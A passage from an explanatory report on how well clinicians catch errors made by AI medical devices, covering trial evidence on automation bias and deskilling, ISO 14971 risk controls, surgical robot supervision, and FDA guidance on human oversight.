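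The numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings defined the groups. A physician who already distrusted an answer may have judged its sources more harshly, despite the instruction to rate the two separately. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a citation gives the clinician something to check, and the source can pass that check even when the answer is wrong, for example by accurately describing a disease the patient does not have.

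Warnings have worked better so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases. Each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

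The researchers derived the traffic light from the ratings of three other language models. This design is suited to planted errors, because an independent model has a fair chance of detecting them. But other models may share the errors a model makes on its own, and the light would then turn green on a wrong answer. The screening tool would have the same limit if its manufacturer added a second model that missed the same faint tumours.

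### Correct advice that clinicians leave unused

Trials of language models also show the opposite failure, in which clinicians gain little from a tool that could have improved their diagnoses considerably. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

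Later trials were more favourable. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians who used GPT-4 for decisions about patient care in a 2025 trial scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion, though physicians and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. These comparisons use written cases, which suit a language model because they contain all the relevant facts. In practice, a physician has to obtain those facts from the patient, so the results do not justify removing the physician. They are evidence that d can be large and that making clinicians more sceptical has a downside.

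### After months of routine use

Experiments like these last only hours, but over months of use a clinician may learn where a device tends to fail, or may search less carefully and lose skill. Most of the clinical evidence on this loss of skill, called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on live video. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

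*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the centres used AI on some days and switched it off on others. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

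Deskilling is one explanation, but the centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The endoscopists may have hurried as a result, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, identifies differences between the patients before and after as a major concern, even though the researchers adjusted for several of them.

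With the AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their rate before they had AI. Either their skill had declined too far for the device to fully make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in detection without AI. The study followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had started with a high detection rate improved, and those who had started with a low rate stayed about the same. The longer follow-up is a strength, but the study covered a single centre and excluded examinations by novices, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*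 notes that the team included developers of the system. Together, the two studies leave open whether introducing AI reduces detection without it, since one found a decline and the other did not.

Neither study measured how often endoscopists found a polyp that the AI had left unmarked. That skill is closer to m, and an endoscopist might retain it when working without AI but not use it when AI is running. Zhou cites an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when the detection system was on. Someone who looks at less of the image has fewer chances to notice what the system missed, even if their skill has not changed.

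### Trials in which supervised AI improved care

A device can improve care overall even when clinicians catch few of its errors. In the lung pathology trial, assistance turned 477 wrong diagnoses into correct ones and coincided with 32 changes from correct to wrong. Trials that compare entire workflows with and without AI also often find that it helps more than it harms.

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Under standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI arm, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software marked suspicious findings for them (Lund University).

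The researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did, because the upper end of the interval was just below the limit of 1.20. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the lead author as saying that the trial was too small to show superiority. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that found AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

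MASAI measured the outcome that matters to patients, which none of the experiments with planted errors did. It also tested a different arrangement from that of the invented screening tool, which has one radiologist read everything. In MASAI, a cancer that the software rated as low risk went to one reader instead of two, so the software's worst errors received the least supervision. The overall result was still good, perhaps because single readers caught many of these cancers, or because the software made few such errors and the extra cancers it helped to find outweighed them. The interval-cancer rate can't distinguish between these explanations, so a manufacturer could cite MASAI as evidence for the benefit of a similar system but couldn't use it to estimate m.

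Results in colonoscopy also favour AI, though less uniformly. Zhou describes a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that had received the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Half of the endoscopists who answered a survey said the devices produced too many false alarms. A three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference in detection, and the unit did not keep the system.

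Some evidence also suggests that clinicians in practice do not simply copy a model's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes by specialists whose patients had used the chatbot from notes by those whose patients had not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the specialists may also have left useful content unused, and the analysis did not examine how they responded to errors.

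### What incident reports show

If clinicians often miss device errors, the resulting injuries might appear in the reports that hospitals, manufacturers and patients send to regulators. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises a study by David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and colleagues, who analysed 266 events involving AI-enabled devices. The events came from six years of reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of medical device problems.

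In 82% of the events, the problem was in acquiring the data the AI needed, and in 11% it was in the device, including its algorithms. Patients were harmed in 16% of events, and another 66% were hazards that could have caused harm. Problems with how people used the devices made up a larger share of the harmful events than of the rest. In one group of reports, people having a heart attack checked themselves with a consumer heart monitor, which displayed "normal sinus rhythm". That reading may have been correct, since a heart can beat in a normal rhythm during a heart attack, but the monitor could not detect heart attacks and its manufacturer had not intended it to. Some of these users delayed seeking help.

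These percentages cover only what people report, which is a poor guide to what goes wrong. When a scanner sends unusable images to the software, the fault is obvious and a technician can report it the same day. An oversight error usually leaves nothing to notice. If the screening tool leaves a tumour unmarked and the reader misses it too, the woman's records show a routine negative result.

Suppose a woman develops symptoms of breast cancer 18 months after a radiologist using an AI tool read her mammogram as clear. Her new doctor treats the cancer and may have no reason to look at the old mammogram. Anyone who does retrieve it has to decide whether the tumour was visible at the time and find out what the tool showed the radiologist, which the clinic may not have stored. They may still attribute the miss to the radiologist because the tool was working as specified. A report that mentions AI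 reaches the FDA only if someone gets past all of these obstacles, and researchers have asked since at least 2024 whether such reports can reveal AI problems at all.

Near misses have a related bias. In 4% of the events in the Macquarie study, a user recognised the danger and intervened. These events can enter the database only if the user caught the error, and a radiologist who overrules a wrong mark has little reason to report an ordinary part of the job. The ratio of near misses to injuries is therefore not a reliable measure of how often supervision works. The database also does not record how many times people used each device, so an analyst cannot calculate a rate from the 266 events. The reports are more useful for finding failures that nobody had thought of, such as the heart monitor's reassuring message.

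### Rates in the laboratory and in the clinic

Experiments have measured fairly well how often clinicians err when shown a wrong AI output. Dermatologists, pathologists and radiologists erred in about half to four-fifths of such cases, depending on the task and their experience. It is much less certain how well these rates apply in a clinic, and there are reasons to think they could be too high or too low.

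Clinicians could catch fewer errors in routine use than in experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, and half of the cases in the ChatGPT trials contained planted errors. The screening tool leaves a cancer unmarked in only 6 of every 10,000 screens. Seeing a wrong output every few minutes gives participants a reason to stay alert that radiologists in a screening clinic don't have. In the flight-simulation experiments of the 1990s, people noticed fewer failures when the automation was consistently reliable. Participants also know that researchers will check their answers.

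In practice, however, a clinician can compare earlier scans, examine the patient or ask a colleague, and is responsible for a real patient. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites an older study from practice of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs. This acceptance rate is lower than the laboratory figures, but checking a reading against the tracing may be easier than finding a faint tumour that nobody has pointed out. With electrocardiograms, researchers can have an expert reread the recordings later to find the accepted errors, without waiting for anyone to report them.

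None of these studies measured how often the same clinicians caught a device's errors when it was new to them and again after months of routine use. The colonoscopy studies come closest, but they tracked detection without AI. A manufacturer of the screening tool could take a provisional range for m from reader experiments, preferably with its own tool and intended readers, but it would have no comparable evidence that the range still holds a year after installation.

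## When a manufacturer may count clinician review as a safety measure

A manufacturer with only a rough idea of how often readers catch its tool's mistakes may still want to enter "a radiologist reviews every image" in the risk file as a risk control. The usual argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. A wrong output harms a patient only if someone acts on it.
2. A qualified person reviews each output first.
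3. That person can recognise a wrong output.
4. That person will do so often enough.
5. The residual risk is therefore acceptable.

The first four statements are factual claims about a particular device and the clinics that use it, so a manufacturer can look for evidence on each.

| Claim | What would make it false | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm requires someone to act on the output | The device acts by itself, other software passes the output on, or a patient comes to harm because nobody acts | A map of every route from the output to the patient, including what happens by default |
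| A qualified person reviews each output | Readers skip cases or sign them in batches, or staff outside the intended specialty use the output | Records from working clinics of who opened which cases, and for how long |
| The reviewer can recognise a wrong output | The reviewer has nothing to compare it with, or finds the same cases difficult as the device does | A test in which intended users search for the device's real errors with ample time |
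| The reviewer will do so often enough | Workload, trust in the device or the rarity of its errors reduces checking | A catch rate from ordinary working conditions, compared with a target set beforehand |
| The residual risk is acceptable | Too many errors get through, or the review causes new ones | A count of harms with and without the review |

### From the output to the patient

The first claim is most plausible for purely advisory tools, but even these can cause harm. If a triage tool fails to flag a scan that shows a bleed in the brain, the scan stays low on the list and the patient can deteriorate before anyone acts.

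A blank result must also count as an output. In the screening example, 9,449 of 10,000 screens carry no mark, and the 6 cancers that the tool missed are all among them. A clinic that took "each output" to mean each mark would review only the other 551 screens.

A clinician's veto protects the patient only if it comes before anything irreversible happens. Shared CAIRE, a university project on AI decision support, studied several kinds of tool, including some that deal with patients outside the consultation room and leave a clinician to approve or veto the decisions later.

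### Recognising a wrong output, often enough

Some outputs are much easier to check than others. COCIR's *Analysis on AI in medical Device Legislation* (2021), a paper from the European trade association for medical imaging and health IT, gives two examples. A doctor can look at a picture of a wound to check software's report of how far it has healed, but has nothing comparable to look at when software predicts delirium before the symptoms are visible. COCIR opposes a general duty to explain AI decisions but accepts that the delirium tool must supply understandable supporting information. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, however, physicians more often abandoned a correct answer when cited sources seemed to support the model's wrong one. Before relying on explanations as a safety measure, a manufacturer therefore needs to test whether they help users catch errors.

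The share of device errors that a reviewer catches is a product of three shares:

catch rate = share reviewed × share of those that a reviewer could recognise × share of those that the reviewer does recognise

In the screening example, m (the share of the tool's misses that the reader also misses) is 1 minus this catch rate. Suppose readers properly review 95% of the images in which the tool has missed a cancer, the cancer is recognisable in 60% of those, and readers recognise 70% of the recognisable cancers. None of these invented figures looks alarming alone, but multiplied together they give a catch rate of about 40%. Lowering the risk by one frequency band would require readers to catch roughly five in six of the tool's misses, so the three shares would have to average about 94%.

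In the two trials with usable counts, clinicians gave the correct final answer less than 40% of the time when the model was wrong. The rate was 34% for the dermatology physicians and 22% for the lung pathologists. At those rates, the reader would also miss four or five of the six cancers the screening tool missed, and the risk would stay in the "probable" band.

Review can also do harm. In the same trials, clinicians were wrong in 10% and 7% of the cases in which the model was right. If the screening reader dismissed correct marks at those rates, the clinic would miss another four or five cancers, for a total of about nine, compared with six if nobody checked the tool. These rates come from other tasks, so they are not estimates for mammography, but they show that a manufacturer can't assume that review reduces missed cancers. The reader would still be useful, because without one the clinic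 would recall 497 healthy women because of false marks. In that case, the risk file should list the reader as a control against unnecessary recalls rather than missed cancers.

Clinicians interviewed for Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM* described the "critical eye" of an experienced clinician as vital for safety, but warned that being too critical would waste the benefits of AI. These are opinions rather than measurements, and they concern experienced clinicians, so a manufacturer that sells its tool to clinics with junior staff needs evidence about junior staff.

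### Where review belongs in the order of controls

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to consider safer design first, then protective measures, then training and information for safety. Clinician review is hard to place in this order because the clinician is not part of the device.

The most specific guidance on the question is ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion to ISO 14971 for devices that use machine learning. Its final draft, which ISO and IEC put to a vote in February 2026, lists "human oversight with intervention mechanisms" among the examples of protective measures. The draft defines this second rank as protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and the intervention mechanism is the only part of human oversight that a device can contain. A manufacturer could still read the example as permission to put the radiologist's review in that rank, but it seems more accurate to rank each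 part of the review separately.

In the screening tool, a lock that keeps a case open until the reader has opened every image is a protective measure. A screen that prompts the reader for a finding before showing the tool's marks might even count as safer design, since the draft includes some user interface features in that category. The last rank includes both the instruction to read every image in full, which is information for safety, and a course on the tool's weaknesses, which is training.

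The draft also puts two less obvious items in the last rank: the strategy for handing control from the device back to the user, and instructions for monitoring and maintaining users' skills. Some of the colonoscopy evidence suggests that readers could lose the ability to find cancers unaided. If they do, the manufacturer's main remedy is therefore to ask the hospital to monitor and maintain their skills, which it may not have the time or staff to do.

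Reading quotas and staffing have no rank because the manufacturer does not control them. Its controls depend on assumptions about them. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* describes a similar division in the EU's AI Act between oversight measures that the provider builds into a system and those that the organisation using it must implement.

The ranking of safety measures determines which options a manufacturer has to consider first, and giving clinician review a higher rank does not make it work better. A company that wants to rely on clinician review should already have considered a more sensitive model, or a check that rejects poor images before the tool analyses them.

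### Showing that the control works

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify separately that each control is implemented and that it is effective. An engineer can verify that the image lock is implemented in an afternoon, by trying to close a case early. To verify that the lock is effective, the manufacturer needs to know whether readers catch more of the tool's misses with it than without it.

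The ISO and IEC draft suggests usability evaluation for this purpose, for example to verify that an intervention feature is effective during human oversight. What the manufacturer learns depends on how it sets up the evaluation. If a tester tells participants to stop an insulin pump and they do so, the manufacturer learns that people can find and operate the control, but not whether they would notice an overdose without being told.

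The draft also advises manufacturers to set a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results don't influence the criteria. The same reasoning applies to the catch rate. A company that measures a rate of 40% and only then decides that 40% is "often enough" has not tested whether the review is adequate.

A manufacturer may have no usable estimate of the catch rate. When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the draft advises judging the risk by severity alone, and it acknowledges that some machine-learning risks may be like this. The manufacturer then cannot count clinician review as a safety measure, because a missed cancer is just as serious whether or not a radiologist looked at the image.

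A manufacturer that knows the tool's own error rate has a less drastic option. It can assume that the reader catches nothing, which sets m at 1, and ask whether 6 missed cancers in 10,000 screens would be acceptable given the tool's benefits. If so, the missed-cancer estimate does not depend on the reader catching anything, although the manufacturer must still count the correct marks that readers dismiss. If not, the safety case depends on the readers' catch rate, and a sentence in the instructions for use is far too little evidence for that rate.

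### What the AI-specific guidance adds

ISO 14971 applies to every kind of medical device, and standards bodies have written companion documents on machine learning. The first was *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to artificial intelligence* (2022), a consensus report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US non-profit that develops standards. The report is usually known as CR34971, and the American National Standards Institute's store now marks it "Historical".

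In 2023 two documents with the same technical content replaced the 2022 report (AAMI, 2023), which the FDA had recognised. AAMI issued the US version as a technical information report, TIR34971, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) issued the UK version as BS/AAMI 34971. None of these documents adds requirements to ISO 14971, and BSI warns readers of its *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) not to cite the document as a specification or code of practice.

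Their main contribution on supervision is to add "overtrust" to the characteristics that a manufacturer has to consider in the risk analysis. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023), a summary by a software vendor, describes overtrust as continuing to depend on a technology even when circumstances call for scepticism. Users may overtrust a device because they are too confident in its ability, underestimate the risk, have a heavy workload, or doubt their own ability.

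The causes on this list call for different controls. A manufacturer can correct an exaggerated belief in the tool by publishing its error rate, but that won't help a radiologist who has too many scans to read. Self-doubt might help explain why wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists more often than very experienced ones in the mammogram experiment. "Overtrust" covers both complacency and automation bias, so an analyst who writes only that word in the hazard table still has to work out whether readers don't look or look but then defer to the tool.

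According to Greenlight Guru, the 2023 guidance also covers how strongly the software's information influences the user, whether it informs or drives clinical management, and whether the system offers the same function without machine learning. If it does, the user can check the model's measurement against a conventional one.

### The 2026 international specification

*How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (BSI, 2023) explains that BSI and AAMI wanted their guide to become the basis for international guidance. The result is ISO/TS 24971-2. A first final draft went to a vote in August 2025 and a second in February 2026. ISO (2026) lists the first edition as published in June 2026, and a national catalogue entry gives the date as 17 June. The technical specification offers guidance, and manufacturers still have to meet the requirements of ISO 14971.

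The published edition excludes large language models and generative AI, according to BSI's page for the UK edition and ISO's own abstract. Catalogue summaries of the drafts can mislead. The summary of the February 2026 draft doesn't mention the exclusion, although the draft's scope clause contains it. Software that uses a language model to draft radiology reports is therefore outside the guidance, but ISO 14971 still applies to it. The gap affects few products in the United States for now. The government figure reported in September included no authorised devices that used generative AI.

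NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a standards and certification organisation, calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky". It argues that the scope contradicts itself because language models fit the specification's own definition of machine learning. This overstates the problem, since a specification can exclude part of a class that it defines. The practical problem is that it is unclear whether the exclusion covers some devices. NSF's examples are a classifier built on a large general-purpose model and a generative network that removes noise from images. Their manufacturers have to decide for themselves whether the guidance applies and justify the decision in the risk file.

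Annex B of the published edition gives 15 rows of example hazards, with the events that could follow, the resulting harms and possible controls. Annex C lists questions for finding hazards, which the specification warns manufacturers not to use as a checklist. Annex D describes six levels of autonomy, from manual support at level 0 to full autonomy with continuous learning at level 5. The 2023 guide instead adapted risk categories that international regulators use for medical software. NSF's main criticism is that the specification identifies what can go wrong but rarely explains how to measure it. Annex B includes overtrust, but a manufacturer is unlikely to find a method for deciding what catch rate is sufficient.

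Under the IEC and ISO draft, manufacturers assessing residual risk should include failures that the device does not communicate to the user. The screening tool's missed cancers are such failures. Under the draft, manufacturers should also evaluate the device's level of autonomy, because a high level can reduce situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, so a supervisor may know less when they need to step in.

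The introductions to these documents differ on how much supervision an autonomous device needs. BSI's 2023 guide notes that machine-learning systems may change their outputs with little or no clinician oversight. ISO's first final draft (2025) allowed devices to choose and carry out a treatment without direct user action, "but only with human oversight". The second dropped "only" and called human oversight critical for safe application. An introduction imposes no duties, and neither draft specifies when the oversight must occur, which is the main question for some devices.

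### A surgical robot too fast to correct

Retinal surgery comes close to the limits of human steadiness, accuracy and touch, according to *Artificial intelligence, robotics and eye surgery* (Urias, Patel and colleagues, 2019). Co-author Peter Gehlbach explains in AAO's *Here come the robots* that surgeons generally can't feel the tiny forces on the retina, but engineers can design robotic tools that detect them. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter for regulatory specialists, argues that a machine-learning robot for eye surgery may require the manufacturer to take the human out of the loop.

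RAPS distinguishes devices that wait for the user after each task, devices that act while the user watches and can intervene, and devices that act too fast for the user to intervene in time. A stop button does not by itself give the surgeon control. Suppose an instrument's tip is a tenth of a millimetre from the retina and drifts towards it at one millimetre per second. It touches the retina after a tenth of a second, but a person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see.

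Supervision in real time can also add risk, because a surgeon who takes over suddenly may not know what the robot was about to do. The ability to intervene reduces injuries only if

e × c > w × h

where e is the number of robot errors that would injure a patient, c is the share of them that the surgeon stops in time, w is the number of unnecessary interventions, and h is the share of those that cause an injury. Suppose that in 10,000 operations the robot would make 10 harmful errors and the surgeon could stop one in ten of them, which prevents 1 injury. If the surgeon also intervened unnecessarily 50 times and 4% of those interventions injured the patient, supervision would cause 2 injuries. With a slower robot, c might rise to 50%, and the same surgeon would prevent 5 injuries and cause 2.

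For the fast robot, RAPS considers continuous oversight and periodic retrospective review the most effective form of human supervision. Reviewers would examine results for individual patients or groups of patients, for example during manufacturers' clinical follow-up after a device goes on sale. They would have time to think and could notice patterns that a surgeon could not see during a single operation.

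However, retrospective review can't help a patient whose retina the robot has already torn. It protects only later patients, and only if the manufacturer changes or withdraws the robot. It also detects rare injuries slowly. If the robot injured one patient in 500, there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing no injuries in the first 1,000 operations. Under ISO 14971, this review is part of post-production monitoring, so the manufacturer cannot use it to lower the estimated risk of the first operation.

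The first patients therefore depend on higher-ranked risk controls. Gehlbach's team is developing force and distance sensors for robotic tools, which could let a robot stop itself faster than a surgeon could stop it. Before the instrument moves, the surgeon can still review the planned path and set boundaries that the instrument may not cross. Surgeons have time to recognise a mistake at that stage, and the manufacturer can measure how often they do.

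RAPS argues for removing the human because human perception and reaction are limited, but outcome data do not yet support this. EyeWiki's *Robotic-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery* cites a 2024 systematic review that found no difference in harm to the eye between robot-assisted and conventional surgery, and no consistent advantage in effectiveness. EyeWiki attributes this to the early stage of the technology. The review covered robots that assist a surgeon, so it doesn't show how a robot would perform alone. A manufacturer that wanted to remove the surgeon's ability to intervene would need to compare injury rates with and without that ability, first in simulation or on models of the eye.

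## What US and European regulators ask about human oversight

A manufacturer that relies on a surgeon's veto or a radiologist's review has to justify that reliance to a regulator as well as in its own risk file. Most of the FDA's expectations about supervision are in guidance, and a manufacturer may take a different approach if it meets the underlying law. The European Union has put more of its expectations into binding law, but in general terms that leave manufacturers and the organisations that certify devices to decide much of what evidence is needed. For the screening tool, the main difference is whether the manufacturer has to show that readers catch errors or only has to make it possible for them to do so.

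### Why the FDA puts severity before probability

The FDA's main guidance on device users is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, finalized in 2016. It distinguishes use-related hazards from hazards caused by device failure. Use-related hazards can arise when a device requires sharper senses or better memory than users have, when it behaves differently from what they expect, or when people use it in ways that the manufacturer could have anticipated but did not consider. The guidance divides each interaction into perceiving information, interpreting it and acting on it. In these terms, the complacent reader described earlier fails at perception and the biased one at interpretation.

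The manufacturer then identifies the critical tasks. A task is critical if performing it wrongly, or not at all, would or could cause serious harm to the patient or user. Harm includes compromised medical care, so a delayed diagnosis counts even though the screening tool has no physical contact with the patient. Reading an unmarked image is therefore a critical task.

ISO 14971 combines severity with probability, but the 2016 guidance gives severity more weight when the manufacturer decides which use errors to address. The FDA's reasons are that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine and that many use errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. The tool leaves a cancer unmarked in only 6 of 10,000 screens, but under the FDA's approach the manufacturer should still study how the reader responds to such a case, because the patient could die.

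This approach has a weakness in radiology, where almost every reading decision could lead to serious harm. When nearly all tasks are critical, severity doesn't help the manufacturer choose between them. The approach also doesn't define how many failures are acceptable once the manufacturer has reduced the risk and tested the device with representative users.

In December 2022 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, on how much human factors information manufacturers should submit. For a modified device, the manufacturer first checks whether the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling have changed. If nothing has changed, a short summary is enough. If something has changed but no critical task is new or affected, the manufacturer explains why no critical task is new or affected. A new device with critical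 tasks, or a change that adds or affects a critical task, calls for a full report with test results.

This sorting could miss AI updates. Suppose the company retrains its tool and the new version marks twice as many healthy screens. Every button and menu stays the same, but the reader now has to pick out the correct marks from many more false ones. The manufacturer would have to recognise this as a change to a critical task.

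### Risks from what the user doesn't know

The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled device software applies this thinking to AI. In Section VII, the FDA asks for a risk management file with a plan, a risk assessment and a report. It quotes its own 1996 explanation of its manufacturing rules, where it wrote that manufacturers should identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions" and include risks from user error in both. The FDA has since replaced those rules with a regulation built on ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management, but the distinction between normal and fault conditions is still useful.

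In normal conditions, the screening tool misses 6 of 60 cancers, and the reader has to find them. A fault might stop the software from displaying any marks, without an error message. The reader would then have to find all 60 cancers unaided, and a reader who took blank images to be low-risk would have no reason to slow down. A hazard analysis would need to cover both normal use and faults to include the 6 ordinary misses and the silent failure.

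The draft also covers "knowledge tasks", in which the user has to understand something rather than operate a control. A reader using the screening tool needs to know that an unmarked image can still contain a cancer, and perhaps that the tool misses more cancers of a certain type. The FDA is concerned about information that users misunderstand, misuse or never receive. For instance, users may not know how well a device performs in different subtypes of a disease, or may be unable to tell that it is no longer working as expected.

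The labelling recommendations address some of these gaps. The manufacturer should explain what the output means, how far the device automates the task and what its known limitations are. It should report performance for important subgroups, with confidence intervals. If a hospital can change the threshold at which the tool marks an image, the end user should be able to see the current setting. The assessment should also cover installing the device and maintaining its performance, since a mistake by an administrator can mislead every reader who uses the system afterwards.

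Better information does not guarantee better checking. The physicians in the Pakistan trial followed planted errors despite their training. The draft partly allows for this by separating the description of an interface from the analysis of whether it controls a risk. For example, a screenshot can show that a warning exists but not that it reduces the risk. An appendix on usability testing is meant to help manufacturers find out whether such measures work.

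For hazards specific to AI, the draft refers manufacturers to AAMI CR34971, a 2022 report that newer documents have replaced. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put both the AI draft and the human factors draft on its B-list, the lower-priority list of documents to finalise. Neither draft was final when FDA drew up the list, and the AI draft is still unfinished.

### When the ability to check keeps software outside FDA regulation

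US law does not treat clinical decision support software as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

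The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the revised test depends partly on whether the software supports a professional's judgement or replaces or directs it. A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the laboratory results and guideline behind the suggestion might qualify. The screening tool can't qualify because it analyses images, even if the radiologist can easily check its marks. Software for patients doesn't qualify either.

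In the 2022 edition of the guidance, the FDA explained why a professional's review might fail. It considered automation bias more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. Urgency adds to the problem because the professional has less time to consider other information. In the January 2026 revision, the FDA was more lenient about single answers. It said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

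This is sensible up to a point, since implausible alternatives would not help a doctor. But the doctor should also check whether only one option is appropriate for a particular patient. If the software has overlooked an allergy, its single recommendation may look as appropriate as a correct one.

The exclusion depends on professionals having an opportunity to review, but the manufacturer does not have to show how often they use it. Because excluded software is not a device, the FDA does not assess this before sale. The software is therefore exempted on the belief that a clinician can check its output, without the regulatory process that might have tested that belief.

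### The discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA took up the same issue in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In it, the agency requests comments and poses 26 questions. The agency says on its web page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate even proposed expectations about evidence. Lenz notes that some of the paper's ideas for monitoring devices after sale may require new legal powers.

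The FDA's discussion paper ranks functions on two axes, independence of action and the consequences of a wrong output. Even a function that only gives information can rank high. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services, gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high.

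The FDA treats informing and directing as two ends of a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also start with general information and drift into instructions, so a manufacturer that tested only single answers could miss the point at which the patient begins to follow them.

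#### Users who cannot spot an error

Several of the FDA's questions concern users, such as patients and generalists, who may be unable to recognise a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering placing measurement, signal-processing and laboratory diagnostic functions higher on the consequences axis, because users often cannot verify the results.

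The concern is justified, but the consequences axis is an odd place for it. A wrong glucose reading does the same damage to a patient who acts on it whether or not someone could have spotted the mistake. Being able to spot it changes the probability that a patient acts on a wrong reading. If a manufacturer added a second, independent measurement for comparison, users would catch more errors, but the injury from an error they missed would be as severe as before, so a rating based on consequences should not improve.

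Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA itself relates the user's ability to evaluate an output to the independent-review condition for decision support. Under that condition, software can fall outside regulation if users are able to check its output, while in the discussion paper their inability to check it would raise the software's risk. In both cases the FDA considers what users are able to do, which the earlier trials showed to be a poor guide to what they actually do.

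#### Evidence about the supervisor

The FDA outlines two stages of testing before sale, the first of which is benchmarking the finished device outside clinical care. Innolitics lists ten elements that a benchmark could cover. The element on communication includes automation bias, and the one for software that carries out several steps by itself includes human checkpoints before irreversible actions. A benchmark can test whether the device stops at a checkpoint, but clinicians have to take part for it to test whether they read an order before approving it.

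The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five approaches. They differ greatly in what they would reveal about supervision:

- Retrospective evaluation runs the device on real patients' past data, after any clinician could have intervened.
- Shadow deployment runs the device in a live clinic but hides its outputs from the staff. Nobody can follow a wrong output, and nobody can catch one.
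- In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play the patients. This could show how a patient-facing device behaves, but an actor may not be misled in the way a frightened patient would be.
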